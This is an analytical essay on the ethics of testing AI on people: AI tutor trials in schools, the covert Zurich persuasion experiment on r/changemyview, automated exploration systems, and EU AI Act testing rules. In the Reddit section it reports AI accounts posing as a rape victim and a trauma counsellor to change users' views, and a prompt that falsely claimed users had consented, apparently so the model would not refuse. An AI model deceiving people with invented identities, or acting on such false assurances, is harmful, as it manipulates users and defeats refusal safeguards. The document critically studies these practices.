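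The chat records would have given an earlier warning. In the first session, about two thirds of the opening messages to GPT Base either asked for the answer or repeated the text of the exercise. A committee could have required a review of these messages and the first exam results before allowing the second session. The researchers could then have changed the tool or stopped using it after one topic instead of four. Stage I should concentrate on how people use a tool, because small trials are better at showing this than at measuring the tool's effects on them.

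None of this makes the GPT Base group unacceptable. Many pupils could already use a similar chatbot at home, the trial covered a limited part of one course, and its result can protect far more pupils than the trial harmed. The school could undo much of the harm by teaching the four topics again, which would satisfy condition 16.

The grading is harder to defend. Both practice and exam scores counted towards pupils' final grades, so that everyone had a reason to try. If the two counted equally, the average score would have been about 30% in the control group, 34% with GPT Base and 48% with GPT Tutor. Pupils who had learned less than the control group would have received better marks, unless the school corrected for this. Marking each pupil only against others in the same group would be a simple way to meet condition 15 and would preserve the incentive to work.

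### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Later trials have mostly tested tutors that, like GPT Tutor, withhold the answer. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, followed pupils at ten high schools in Taipei through a five-month Python programming course from January to June 2025. All the pupils had the same chatbot. Half received exercises in a fixed order, and an algorithm chose the exercises for the other half, based partly on their conversations with the chatbot and how they edited their code.

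In a final exam without AI, pupils with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues write that by some estimates this equals six to nine months of schooling, which is surprising for changing the order of exercises in a five-month course. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether either AI tutor was better than none. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 pupils who took part, after exclusions for reasons such as dropping out and cheating. Dropout did not differ significantly between the two groups.

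In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County practised mathematics on a computer program, with or without generative AI support. A mastery rule required some pupils to give three correct answers in a row before moving on. Pupils with AI attempted fewer questions but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. On a test one week later, the most encouraging result was for AI combined with the mastery rule, but even that gain was only marginally significant and concentrated on material the pupils had practised.

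The delayed test is an improvement on an exam in the same session. Together, the three trials suggest that a carefully designed tutor can avoid the harm found in Turkey, but the evidence that it teaches more than ordinary practice is still weak.

### Consent and withdrawal in a classroom

Dekker and colleagues think existing ethics committees can largely handle information, withdrawal, compensation and the protection of vulnerable subjects. This may be too optimistic for schools. Parents usually have to consent on a child's behalf, and the child should still be able to refuse. But the request often comes through the school that grades the child, which makes refusal awkward. In the Turkish trial, one of the researchers had chaired the school's mathematics department and led the writing of the exercises. Her knowledge of the curriculum was valuable, but someone without influence over grades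 should ask for consent in a trial like this.

Some researchers want to waive consent for minor changes to teaching software. EdSurge's *Is It Ethical to Run Learning Experiments On Students Without Their Knowledge?* (2021) reports a proposal for a shared checklist of cases in which they may do so. Collin Lynch, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, asked how anyone can know that a test is harmless before running it. GPT Base illustrates the problem, because a chat window that helps with homework looks harmless, and pupils' practice results were excellent. The harm only showed in the exam. Researchers can reasonably waive consent when they change the colour of a button, but not when they change how much of the thinking a pupil does.

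The Taipei trial shows that consent is feasible on a large scale. Its government partners helped obtain informed consent, and a review board at the University of Pennsylvania approved the study. However, the pupils had signed up for a course that gave them a certificate they could use in college applications, so they were probably more motivated than an average class. Stage III requires a representative sample. If reluctant pupils stay out, researchers don't learn what happens when a school makes the tool compulsory for them. Researchers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by recording how many pupils refuse and comparing the earlier grades of those who refuse with those of the participants.

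Pupils can withdraw easily only if the ordinary lesson is still available. A pupil in a GPT Base class could have closed the laptop and used the textbook, as the control classes did. But if the practice score counts towards the final grade, withdrawing can lower a pupil's grade. A pupil who refused GPT Tutor might have scored about 28% in practice, while classmates who used it averaged 65%. Schools should therefore leave the practice score out of the grade for anyone who withdraws.

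A pupil also can't opt out of the tool's effects on the class. If everyone else is typing to a chatbot, a pupil who refuses has nobody to discuss the exercise with. When several pupils in a class refuse, it may be fairer to move the whole class to the control group.

The right to withdraw is also of little use to someone who doesn't notice the harm. In surveys after each exam, pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't. These pupils see no reason to leave, so the researchers have to monitor the exam results and withdraw the tool on the pupils' behalf.

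### Dependence as lock-in

Pupils, like industries, can become locked in to a technology if they rely on it for a skill instead of learning that skill themselves. A school can cancel its licence quickly but may then need months to teach what pupils missed.

The Turkish pupils valued the tool even when it had harmed their results. Bastani and colleagues asked how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have it. Pupils who had used GPT Base offered over two minutes more than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor offered almost four. This suggests that pupils' demand for a tool is poor evidence that it helps them learn. It doesn't prove dependence, since anyone would like help in an exam.

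Few people consider dependence on calculators harmful, but Bastani and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is different because it replaces a much broader range of skills and is unreliable, so its users need the skills to check it. Their point about reliability is weaker now, because newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023. But more reliable answers could make the dependence worse, because pupils who copy them get good marks until the exam, without the earlier bad marks they would get by copying from a tool that is right only half the time.

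The worry now extends beyond mathematics. FutureEd's *From the Field* discusses *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026 that had not been peer-reviewed, and uses the phrase "cognitive surrender" for pupils who skip the mental work that leads to learning. By contrast, *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI can help disadvantaged students regulate their own learning if the tool is not allowed to supply answers and follows clear safety rules. The tool's design matters, but four sessions or even five months are too short to show the effects of years of use. A school that adopts an AI tutor could set regular exams without it and agree beforehand how large a drop in results would end its use. This would satisfy condition 6 better than a clause in the licence.

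### Whether automation is the right scale

GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model in the same kind of lesson, under the same supervision. They would be at the same or nearly the same level on Molenaar's scale. Yet GPT Base lowered exam scores, while GPT Tutor had no detectable effect on them. The difference came from the instructions to the model, which the scale does not measure.

A general chatbot creates a further problem because it has no fixed level. A teacher may use it to draft a worksheet (level 2), her class may practise with it (level 4), and a pupil may have it explain a whole topic with no teacher involved (level 6). A committee can classify the use that a researcher proposes, but a pupil can switch to another use by typing a different prompt.

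Dekker and colleagues concede that the scale is too crude to capture every difference between tools, and that their procedures do not fully solve dual use, in which a tool made for one purpose also serves a harmful one. For example, a language model that gives feedback on an essay can also write the essay for a pupil who wants to cheat. Dekker and colleagues expect the search for side effects to reveal some of these harmful uses.

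But many uses never come before a committee. *Artificial Intelligence and Education* describes generative AI as entering schools "through the backdoor", because pupils find it themselves and use it for homework. By then it is too late to scale it up deliberately. Dekker and colleagues argue that trials are still worthwhile after a technology has spread, for example to decide whether state-funded schools should adopt it. Finding a control group becomes difficult, however, because researchers can keep chatbots out of a 90-minute session but can hardly keep them out of pupils' homes for a year.

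The level of automation is also a poor measure of what is at stake. A vocabulary game that runs by itself for ten minutes is at level 6, so a public committee would have to approve a trial. A program that advises teachers which pupils to move to a lower mathematics class is at level 2, so a trial would need approval only from an ethics committee and a local council. If its advice is biased and teachers usually follow it, the program could do far more damage than the game.

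Dekker and colleagues defend the scale as a way to track responsibility, and it works well for that purpose. If the teacher is no longer checking what the system tells pupils, someone else has to. The level should therefore determine who monitors the experiment and how actively. The amount of testing and public approval the experiment needs should depend more on how serious and lasting the possible harm is, and on whether the tool can do pupils' work for them.

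The 2024 proposal was, by its own account, purely theoretical. A follow-up, *Usable procedures for responsible experiments with artificial intelligence in education* (2026), asked 21 members of Dutch ethics boards to review a set of procedures in two rounds. The set now included stopping rules proportionate to the risk. After the first round, the researchers clarified the terms and distinguished general-purpose AI from AI made for education, which addresses part of the problem with chatbots. In the second round, all members agreed the procedures were clear and useful. But they thought regular boards could handle most cases and saw no need for automatic referral to a specialised committee.

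Their view makes sense for the vocabulary game. But they were judging their own competence, and expertise does not give a board a mandate from pupils and parents. The study also measured whether board members liked the procedures, not whether the procedures prevent harm. No research team appears to have published a school trial that used them. Without such a trial, researchers could give ethics boards the plans of completed but unpublished trials, and provide the procedures to only some of the boards. They could then see which boards ask for the safeguards that turned out to matter.

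## Covert persuasion tests on online users

Researchers who study persuasion have a special reason not to ask for consent, because people who know someone is trying to change their minds may resist. For this reason, a team linked to the University of Zurich did not ask users of an online forum for consent before trying to change their views. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's AI-run accounts posed as people in the forum, and the team told the forum only afterwards.

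### The experiment on r/changemyview

The forum, r/changemyview, is a Reddit community of almost four million users. A user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the user awards a "delta" to any comment that changes his view. The rules prohibit AI-generated comments.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three conditions. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, another model also read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The software generated sixteen replies to each post, an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed it for harmful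 content.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments in total, and heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* mentions 13 accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts' invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

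The prompt for guessing users' traits also falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Presumably this was meant to stop the model from refusing.

The AI comments won deltas 18% of the time with personal profiles, 17% without them and 9% in the community's own style, compared with about 3% for human comments. The profiles, which were the most intrusive part of the study, made no detectable difference. The large apparent advantage over human users does not come from a randomised comparison, because the researchers randomised only between the three AI conditions and human users choose which posts to answer. The researchers also dropped 583 posts, more than half the total,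 because they had since been deleted. A comment from a supposed rape victim may also win a delta through its false testimony as well as its argument.

### Advice that nobody had to follow

The project had gone to an ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study, but its advice is not legally binding, and they broke the forum's rules anyway.

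The researchers first told the moderators about the experiment after it had ended, and asked to inform the members. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) describes more than a month of talks. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused both. On 26 April 2025 the moderators told the community themselves.

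They had also complained to the university, which issued a formal warning to the principal investigator but would not block publication. It replied that the project yielded important insights and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. After the public reaction, the university changed its position and promised an investigation, a stricter review process and consultation with online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, gave up publication and stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

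It remained unclear who was responsible. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher started the study only after leaving in September 2024, and that responsibility therefore lies with the researchers. But the researchers were anonymous. Although the death threats make this understandable, it left users with no named person to hold to account or ask for compensation, which conditions 9 and 16 require. An institution could have taken on that role without naming the researchers.

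### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. Someone who uses AI accounts to manipulate a forum will not announce it, so a realistic test needs participants who don't know about it. They also pointed out that users of r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views, and that a team member had reviewed every comment. They said the potential benefits substantially outweighed the risks, in a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

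In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that research without prior consent can be acceptable if the study carries only the risks of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge seems worth the waiver. Researchers must then tell the participants as soon as possible what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. Hurst says that research in a community also requires permission from whoever is in charge of it, so a researcher who wants to study a school has to ask the school first.

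Hurst thinks the study probably could not be classed as low-risk, because the AI posed as a trauma therapist. A researcher had read the comments, but this did not prevent the impersonation. The researchers' defence that no comment advocated a harmful position suggests that they were checking for dangerous opinions, but a comment can express a harmless opinion and still be falsely presented as a rape victim's.

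Hurst concedes that she might not have foreseen these personas if she had been on the committee. The exact biographies may have been a surprise, like the loopholes that AI agents find in their tasks, but the general tendency to invent personal stories was foreseeable. If a personal story makes a reply more convincing, a tournament for the best reply will tend to select replies with personal stories, and a language model has no true ones. The researchers could have forbidden all claims of personal experience.

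Realism also didn't require the researchers to leave out the moderators, since users could have remained unaware even if the moderators had known and agreed. The moderators might have refused, but that is no reason not to ask. One of them told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. Their permission would not have amounted to the democratic approval in condition 11, since they have no clear mandate from four million users, but they do enforce the rules that users rely on when deciding whom to trust.

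That trust can suffer even if no individual is harmed. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still believe they were talking to humans on r/changemyview, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The researchers reported that no user had said they suspected AI of writing the accounts' comments. Reddit, however, told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

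In a well-known precedent, Facebook changed how much positive content appeared in users' news feeds for one week in 2012 and found a small effect on what they posted. When the study became widely known in 2014, critics objected to the covert manipulation, and Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, told The Atlantic that the Reddit experiment felt "a lot more personal". Facebook had rearranged posts that people's friends really wrote, whereas the Zurich accounts replied to individuals under false identities.

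### Whether the deception was necessary

Researchers can study AI persuasion with people who know they are in a study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 such participants in 18,978 conversations. In most experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who received a fee, time to prepare and the chance of a £1,000 prize. The AI moved participants 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the elite debaters did.

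All the participants knew they were in an experiment and gave informed consent, but nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The Zurich team said it had to withhold this same fact.

Consent also had a scientific advantage. The researchers could contact the participants again to see whether the effect lasted, whereas a delta on Reddit shows only that someone was persuaded at the time. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again, and the AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

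The Zurich team could not have known these results in 2024, but consent-based methods already existed. The team's argument about realism still has some merit, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid volunteers for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and they acknowledge that people who would not sign up may respond differently.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions closer to everyday use. He assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One chatbot argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing this purpose. Over eight weeks, it shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

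| Study | What people knew | What they did not know | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Nothing about the experiment | That AI wrote the comments and some identities were invented | Deltas for 9% to 18% of AI comments |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | That they were in a study | Whether their partner was human | AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points |
| Kalla | That they were using a chatbot | That it was trying to change their view | A shift of 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks |

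Kalla's result supports the Zurich team on one point, because it suggests that the setting matters a great deal. It also suggests that researchers can create a fairly realistic setting without entering a public forum unannounced. However, none of the consent-based studies tested an AI posing as an ordinary member of a community.

Covert persuasion tests might be possible with consent. Researchers could ask forum members to agree that some replies to their posts over the next six months may come from AI accounts. Members would probably be suspicious at first and then mostly forget about it, and comparing the first weeks with the last would give some idea of how much the warning mattered. People who refuse might still be easier or harder to persuade than those who agree. This uncertainty is a real drawback, but it seems modest compared with experimenting on people who never had a choice. Researchers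 may need to hide which accounts are AI, but the Zurich team did not show that it had to hide the experiment itself.

### When the AI runs the experiment

In Zurich, the researchers chose the three conditions and decided how to divide the posts among them. On many online platforms, software continuously assigns the conditions without a researcher. Bird, Barocas and colleagues call this autonomous experimentation in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016). They warned that its particular risks had received too little attention, although companies were already trying such techniques on a massive scale and the same questions arose in transport and healthcare.

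A system exploits when it gives people the option that has worked best so far, and explores when it gives some people another option to find out whether it is better. A system that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre option because it never tries the alternatives. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) describes the combination of the two as an experimentation loop, in which platforms mix personalised suggestions with fairly random ones and learn from how people respond.

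The simplest rule of this kind works as follows. For each user, the system explores with a fixed probability *ε*, which means that it picks one of its *k* options at random. Otherwise, it picks the current favourite. It then records the outcome, updates its estimates and moves on to the next user. Out of *N* users, the number who get an option that the system already believes to be worse is on average

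*N* × *ε* × (*k* − 1)/*k*.

Suppose a bank's app shows a million users a scam warning every day, in one of two versions. Of the users who see version A, 4% ignore it, compared with 5% for version B. The system has already found that A seems better, but it still explores by picking a version at random for 10% of users, or 100,000 people. Half of them get A anyway, and the other 50,000 get B. About 500 more people ignore the warning each day than if everyone had seen A. With five versions instead of two, 80,000 people would get a version believed to be worse.

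Exploration initially exposes fewer people to B, the worse version, than a conventional test, which would have shown it to 500,000 people by giving each version to half the users. But exploration has no end date, unlike a conventional test. If the system makes a new random choice for each user every day, a 10% exploration setting gives each user a 5% chance of seeing B on any one day. Over 30 days, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

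The bank learns almost nothing from most of this exposure. After one day, the estimated difference between the versions has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, and the true difference is ten times as large. From the second day on, the experiment hardly meets condition 1, which allows an experiment only if there is no other reasonable way to learn. B might become the better version if the scam changes, but the bank could watch for this with much less exploration. At an exploration rate of 0.1%, only 500 people a day would see B. More sophisticated rules explore less as the evidence grows.

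Nobody decided that a particular customer should get the worse warning, but an engineer set the exploration rate, perhaps by leaving a default value in place, and someone chose the options and the outcome to measure. A review body can examine those choices, and condition 9 requires a named person to be responsible for each. Doctors who run a clinical trial are supposed to be uncertain which treatment is better, but a system that keeps exploring at a fixed rate still gives people the option it rates lower after the uncertainty has gone. This matters a great deal when the system chooses fraud warnings or controls a car. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the risk of autonomous exploration to that of releasing an untested system.

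In the bank's experiment, somebody wrote both versions and could have shown them to a committee, but a language model can write a new version for every user. If the Zurich software had used each delta to improve its next replies, it would have been searching for whatever changes minds, and nobody could have listed its tactics beforehand.

Users may not know they are in an experiment. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor argues that companies now release software in "continual beta" and observe people as they use it. She wants regulators to update their definition of an experiment to include such testing, which affects more people than a single visible group.

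### Consent to a procedure

If an AI system invents its own treatments, nobody can list the possible outcomes for people to accept or refuse, but people can still agree to how the experiment will be run. Patients in a randomised drug trial do something similar when they agree to let chance decide their treatment, although they know what the possible treatments are.

For an AI system that tests arguments on forum users, such an agreement could cover four things:

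- **Limits.** The system may not claim personal experience, guess a user's ethnicity or health, or enter discussions about trauma. It may contact each user only a certain number of times.
- **Monitoring.** A named person reads a sample of the conversations every week, and someone outside the project can see the full record.
- **Stopping.** The experiment ends on a fixed date, or earlier if there is a serious complaint or a breach of the limits. Any user can leave at any time.
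- **Debriefing.** Users learn by a fixed date which accounts were AI and what the system tried on them, and they can withdraw their data.

The agreement can include some deception. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists who study misinformation, are cited by Swissinfo as saying that researchers may disguise the exact purpose of a study, for instance by saying that it is about news in general rather than fake news. But researchers should tell people at the outset that they are taking part in research and get their explicit consent to use their data. A participant can likewise agree not to know which of her conversation partners are human.

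Consent to a procedure can end up permitting almost anything if the limits are as vague as "we will act responsibly". The limits have to be specific enough for an outsider to detect a breach, and people must be able to refuse without losing the service. A clause in a website's terms of use usually fails both requirements. If the developers give the system new tools or let it discuss new subjects, they need to ask for consent again, in addition to obtaining whatever consent the law requires.

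The agreement also depends on someone enforcing the limits. The Zurich team had a review procedure, but its comments still included one in which the AI posed as a rape victim. A user who had agreed to "human review of every comment" would have gotten that review but little protection from it.

One person's agreement does not cover everyone else, either. Many people read a forum without posting and, like pedestrians near an automated car, are exposed to the system without interacting with it. A rape survivor who reads a fake survivor's story has not agreed to anything, and the users who did agree cannot agree for her. They also cannot agree to risk the trust between members, because it belongs to the whole community. These effects still require collective approval under condition 11.

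Researchers owe participants a debriefing as a matter of honesty, but it may not undo the effects of the deception. Someone who changed his mind because of an invented biography may keep the new opinion after forgetting where it came from. Learning that a sympathetic fellow victim was a computer program may also hurt more than never finding out. Researchers who rely on debriefing to reverse a deception's effects should therefore check whether it worked by measuring participants' views again afterwards.

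## The EU's rules for testing AI in real conditions

The ethics committee in Zurich could only give advice, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several of the conditions for a responsible experiment into legal duties. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public service. A company that wants to test such a system on real people before selling it can either join a regulatory sandbox, a test programme that a public authority supervises, or run its own test under Articles 60 and 61.

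### Sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act describes a sandbox as a controlled environment for developing and testing an innovative AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority advises on risks and how to comply with the law. Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report, which can speed up the official check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

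The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines for infringing the Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties. This seems sensible, because freedom from fines gives companies a reason to show the authority their problems, and an injured person can still claim compensation.

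Under Article 59, developers in a sandbox may reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, the environment or transport. For example, a hospital's old scans could help train a tumour detector. The developer must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the data in an isolated environment, and make no decisions about the patients based on this processing. Article 59 does not require the developer to ask the patients for permission again.

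A sandbox can also include tests on members of the public. Article 58 then requires the authority and the company to agree on safeguards, but it doesn't list consent among them.

### Tests outside a sandbox

A company that tests a high-risk system outside a sandbox must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries that do not recognise tacit approval. An overworked authority can therefore approve a test without reading the plan.

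The company must also register the test in an EU database. The test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority and explains why. People with suitable training and authority must oversee the test. Inspectors can demand information and arrive unannounced, so they don't have to rely on the company's own summary. California's regulators relied on such a summary the morning after the Cruise crash. The company must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system promptly, and it is liable for damage under ordinary liability law.

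Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent before the test. The company must explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, the right to refuse, and how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage, and they can have their personal data deleted. People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability must receive appropriate protection.

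Van de Poel replaced individual consent with collective approval, whereas the AI Act requires both. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, so bystanders have no veto. Article 61 gives them no right to information either.

### Police tests without consent

The Act lets law enforcement test an AI system without the subjects' consent where asking for it would prevent the test. Suppose the police want to find out whether software can recognise wanted people in a railway station. If they asked for consent, anyone avoiding arrest would refuse or use another station. In such tests, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the police must delete their personal data afterwards.

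Taken literally, the ban on negative effects is breached if an officer stops a traveller because the software has mistaken her for a suspect. The safest way for the police to comply is to act on none of the software's matches and check their accuracy later. Volunteers could play the wanted people, which would raise the question of whether the test needed the other travellers' faces at all.

Deleting the data protects privacy but can also destroy evidence that something went wrong. The record of a police test goes into a secure non-public section of the EU database, so a traveller can't look it up, and she can't withdraw from a test she doesn't know about. An independent inspector should therefore examine the results before the police delete them. Article 60 doesn't require this, but the authority's general power to inspect would allow it.

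### Which conditions became duties

The table compares the duties in Articles 57 to 61 with van de Poel's sixteen conditions.

| No. | Condition | Legal duty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No other reasonable way to learn | The test lasts no longer than necessary | Weak |
| 2 | Monitoring | Qualified oversight, inspections, incident reports | Good |
| 3 | Ability to adapt or stop | Mitigation, suspension, recall | Good |
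| 4 | Containment | Safeguards in the sandbox or testing plan | Partial |
| 5 | Scaling up | A time limit, but no small first step | Weak |
| 6 | No lock-in | None | **Gap** |
| 7 | Resilience | None | **Gap** |
| 8 | Expected social benefits | Public interest, but only for reused data | Weak |
| 9 | Clear responsibilities | An agreement between the developer and any partner using the system | Good |
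| 10 | Information | Explanation before consent | Good for participants |
| 11 | Approval by a legitimate body | Approval by the authority, possibly tacit | Partial |
| 12 | A say for subjects | None | **Gap** |
| 13 | Withdrawal | At any time, without disadvantage | Good, except in police tests |
| 14 | Protection of the vulnerable | Appropriate protection, by age or disability | Partial |
| 15 | Fair distribution | None | **Gap** |
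| 16 | Reversal or compensation | Reversible outputs, liability | Partial |

The Act best covers what happens during a test, and its gaps mostly concern effects on institutions and groups. For example, an employer testing recruitment software could dismiss its recruiters and have nobody left who can draw up a shortlist when the test reaches its six-month limit. It may then be locked in to buying the software, whatever the test results, and losing the recruiters' skills also makes the employer less resilient.

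A developer could also test its software on people applying for cleaning jobs and sell the corrected version to banks, so one group would bear the errors and another would benefit. The applicants could refuse to take part or leave, but they would have no say in the plan. Article 85, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows anyone who suspects an infringement to complain to the authority. But a complaint comes after the decisions about the test have been made, whereas an advisory council like the one Dekker and colleagues proposed for schools could influence them.

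The European Commission could reduce some of these gaps without a new law, because Article 60 requires it to specify what a testing plan must contain. It could require each plan to start with a small group of participants and to name the staff who will keep doing the work by hand until the test ends.

### A system that ranks job applicants

Article 60 also requires that a system's predictions, recommendations or decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded". The Act does not define either verb. People can disregard an output before anyone acts on it, by proceeding as if they had never received it, while reversing it means restoring the earlier situation after someone has acted on it.

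Suppose 400 people apply for one job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications before choosing ten people to interview. She can disregard the ranking within those 20, for instance by preferring number 14 to number 3. She can't disregard it for the other 380, because all she knows about them is that the software ranked them low. At five minutes each, reading all 400 applications would take her 33 hours, while reading 20 takes an hour and 40 minutes. The software is useful because it saves this time, so in ordinary use she will rarely disregard its ranking beyond the top 20.

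In a test, the employer can set aside the 33 hours. Recruiters could choose the ten without seeing the ranking and then compare their choices with the software's. The ranking would affect nobody, and the developer would learn which good candidates the software misses. But the developer wouldn't learn how recruiters behave when they rely on the ranking. Learning that would require a second stage, in which recruiters see the ranking but also read a random selection of the low-ranked applications.

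The employer can easily reverse the ranking until the interviews begin. Once somebody has signed the contract, the job is gone, and a wrongly rejected applicant can get at most compensation or an interview for the next vacancy. Reversal also affects other people, because if the employer agrees that the applicant ranked 40th belongs in the top ten, it must either drop somebody or hold an eleventh interview.

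Consent has a similar limit. An applicant who refuses to let the software rank her still competes with people it has ranked highly, so the software affects her chances. She may also fear that refusing will count against her, even though the Act forbids any disadvantage. The employer could reduce that fear by keeping the consent forms away from whoever makes the hiring decision.

### An agent that sends the rejection letters

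Now suppose the employer uses an AI agent that reads the 400 applications, invites ten people and emails rejections to the other 390 overnight. The agent misreads foreign degree certificates, and 60 of the rejected applicants deserved a closer look. The recruiter discovers this three days later.

She can restore an earlier version of the agent, withdraw the 60 decisions and write to the people concerned. But some of them may have accepted a worse job in the meantime, which withdrawing the decisions would not undo. Nobody could disregard the agent's decisions either, because it carried them out before anyone saw them.

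The wording of the reversibility requirement suggests that lawmakers were thinking of advice that a person reads and then follows. The requirement covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, but not content, which the Act's definition of an AI system also lists as an output. A company could argue that a letter is content and so doesn't have to be reversible, though the argument is weak because the letter carries out a decision. The rule would be clearer if it mentioned actions.

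The employer could meet the requirement by holding the letters for three days until a person approves them. But checking 390 applications at five minutes each takes over 32 hours, so the reviewer will be tempted to approve them all at once. The EU's data protection supervisor warns in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

Checking a random sample of rejections helps with common faults. If 60 of the 390 rejections are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only four are wrong, the chance is about 19%. A short delay and a sample can therefore stop a systematic error if the reviewer recognises it. An applicant with an unusual problem, however, has to be able to object herself, so her rejection letter should explain how to get a person to review the decision before the job is filled.

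A company can still meet the requirement when outputs are actions, but only by limiting which actions the agent takes alone. It could let the agent acknowledge applications and suggest interview times, where mistakes do little harm, but delay rejections. If an agent has to act immediately and nobody can undo the result, it fails the requirement, and Article 60 does not permit the test. That is reasonable for rejection letters, which can wait three days, but would be much harder to accept for an emergency brake, which is useless if it waits for approval.

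### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table is based mainly on the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Subject | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for each country to have a sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
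| EU-level sandboxes | Only for EU institutions | The Commission's AI Office may also open one |
| Tests outside sandboxes | Listed uses, such as employment and policing | Also products such as medical devices, and, where a country allows it, vehicles and aircraft |
| Plans for real-world tests in a sandbox | No rule on combining them | Part of the sandbox plan, where applicable |

The AI Office's sandbox would be for systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Many AI agents are in the first group.

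A new Article 60a covers tests of AI in vehicles and aircraft. Countries that want to allow these tests must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and require an agreed testing plan. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, among them consent, qualified oversight, withdrawal, incident reporting and liability. But the list of required conditions stops at point (j), so it omits reversibility, which is point (k). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives reasons for allowing the tests but not for this omission.

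Lawmakers probably dropped the reversibility requirement for cars because nobody can reverse a collision. But dropping it entirely goes too far, because a car's software also produces outputs that people can reverse, such as a decision to refuse a passenger or close a route. Lawmakers could have kept the requirement for those outputs and asked for stricter containment and guaranteed compensation for the rest. The consent requirement doesn't make up for the omission, because it covers passengers, who participate in the test, but probably not pedestrians. Pedestrians' protection depends on the general duty to ensure a high level of safety and on whatever permit the country requires for road tests.

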